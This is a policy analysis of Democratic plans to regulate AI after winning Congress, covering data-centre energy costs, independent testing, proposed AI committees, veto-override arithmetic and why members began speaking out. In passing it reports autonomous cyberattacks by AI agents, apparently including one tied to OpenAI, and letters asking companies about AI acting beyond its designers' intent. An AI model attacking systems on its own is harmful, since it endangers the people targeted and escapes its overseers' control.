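The Democrats won in November, so from January they will choose the committee chairs and decide what comes to a vote. They plan a "flood" of AI bills, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The main subjects are electricity costs near data centres, independent testing of advanced AI and companies' liability for harm. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the party argues the rapid growth of AI demands action. Its leaders' plans do not include a ban.

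Chuck Schumer, who is expected to become Senate majority leader, has named protection from higher energy costs as one of his priorities. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, wants a single large bill covering data centres' electricity costs, water use and secrecy, according to the trade site Broadband Breakfast. Both men would regulate how companies build data centres. A stricter bill from March 2026 would stop construction until AI is "safe and effective", its profits benefit workers, and data centres no longer raise utility bills or harm communities (WCBM).

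Voters seem to prefer regulation here too. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for banning local data centres fell sharply when people could choose rules instead. For someone worried about superintelligence, rules could even make things worse. If companies have to build their own power stations and stop raising their neighbours' bills, local opposition may fade and data centres will go up faster.

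Democrats will also be able to make witnesses attend, and Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October several senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report any cases of their AI doing things its designers did not intend. The companies could fairly safely ignore a letter from the minority party, but not a subpoena from a committee chair. Hearings could supply the evidence about dangerous abilities that a later law would need, though they would not restrict anyone themselves.

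#### A new committee

*Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating in November how to establish guardrails quickly, and that one senator proposed a select committee. Ruben Gallego of Arizona had suggested one in September, and Ted Lieu had privately proposed the same idea to House Democratic leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided by November. Some members disliked the proposal because existing committees would lose some of their jurisdiction.

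A select committee's usefulness would depend on its powers. Select committees can often investigate but can't send bills to the floor. If this one couldn't, the existing committees would still have to write the law. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported a select committee because it could "do that work for me", which suggests that other committees might also stop studying AI and wait for it.

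Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, wants a stronger body, a committee of both chambers modeled on the 1946 Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The atomic energy committee could write legislation and dominated American nuclear policy for three decades. It also promoted nuclear power while overseeing it, so a similar committee might become just as attached to AI.

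In the House, Beyer, Nathaniel Moran and George Whitesides are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group with no power over bills. Whitesides, a California Democrat, calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI "a false choice". A ban would need members like these, who already take the danger seriously and work across party lines, but they have organised around an alternative to a ban.

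### What a bill still has to get through

The midterms make it easier for some bills to get through committee, the first step. Maria Cantwell of Washington state, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is likely to replace Ted Cruz as its chair. She wants strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards", so a testing bill should get a hearing much more easily in 2027. A ban might get one too, but a chair can hold only so many hearings and will probably favour bills that can attract Republicans.

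The bill would then need 60 votes in the Senate and, if Trump vetoes it, two-thirds of both chambers. A party with a bare majority of 51 senators needs nine votes from the other side to end debate and 16 to override a veto. In the House, a party with 218 seats would need another 72 votes to override. Each extra seat the Democrats hold in either chamber lowers the number they need there by one. Only a handful of Republicans joined the calls for action in September, and calling for action is much easier than voting against a president of one's own party.

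Democrats could instead put AI rules in a bill that Congress must pass every year, such as the one that authorises defence spending. The bill would still face the 60-vote requirement and a possible veto, but blocking it would be more awkward. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects online platforms from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him within ten days. A modest testing requirement could plausibly pass this way, but Republicans who would accept one for the sake of the defence budget might not accept a ban on the country's most valuable technology.

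Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that the probability of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate", because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican from Kentucky, thinks Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it". Part of the industry is at least less resistant to restrictions than it was. Newsweek reports that Amodei would accept a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, though he thinks this is unlikely.

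### Who or what changed Congress?

Coxon's post can't have caused the Sanders and Casar bill, because Sanders had announced it five days earlier (Axios). The Kill Switch Act was already before Congress at the end of July, about a week after news of the OpenAI attack (Fortune, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026), House Democrats were already preparing an AI framework for 2027 in June, and members were introducing AI bills under pressure from voters over jobs, local communities and, increasingly, national security.

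The insiders' warnings explain the sudden rise in members speaking up. Dozens did so within three days, many in direct response to Coxon and his colleagues. The attacks by AI agents probably made the warnings more believable, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) treats the attacks as the main reason for Congress's interest. Coxon's post might have had little effect in 2024.

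Years of briefings may have prepared some offices to respond. An aide who had already heard ControlAI's argument could have drafted a statement in an afternoon, while others were still working out what superintelligence meant. Comparing the offices ControlAI briefed with the rest would be as misleading as comparing legislators who did and didn't get calls. But since its small staff can't brief everyone at once, ControlAI could choose at random which offices to brief first. That would cost almost nothing and show much more reliably whether briefings make offices more likely to respond.

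The effect of calls and letters is harder to judge. ControlAI counts the messages people send, but the useful figures would be those in each office's weekly report, showing how many constituents got in touch about superintelligence, in which week, and what they asked for. Journalists can't demand these reports, because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether members who heard from more constituents were more likely to speak up, or whether the calls came before members took a position. Even the reports would not prove that the calls changed members' positions, since Coxon's post probably alarmed constituents and legislators at the same time.

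ControlAI's tools produced at most a few messages per office per week before the summer, so calls about superintelligence were probably not decisive. They may have mattered more in particular districts, and calls from other groups would add to the total.

Anger about data centres best explains the party leaders' decisions. Johnson saw no need to regulate AI itself but still scheduled a narrow bill on data centres in September. Schumer, whose party wants to regulate AI, also included data centres' energy costs among his priorities. Both leaders responded to voters who had higher electricity bills or a building site nearby. Like the campaigners for an AI ban, these voters were pressing their representatives, but about something they could already see.
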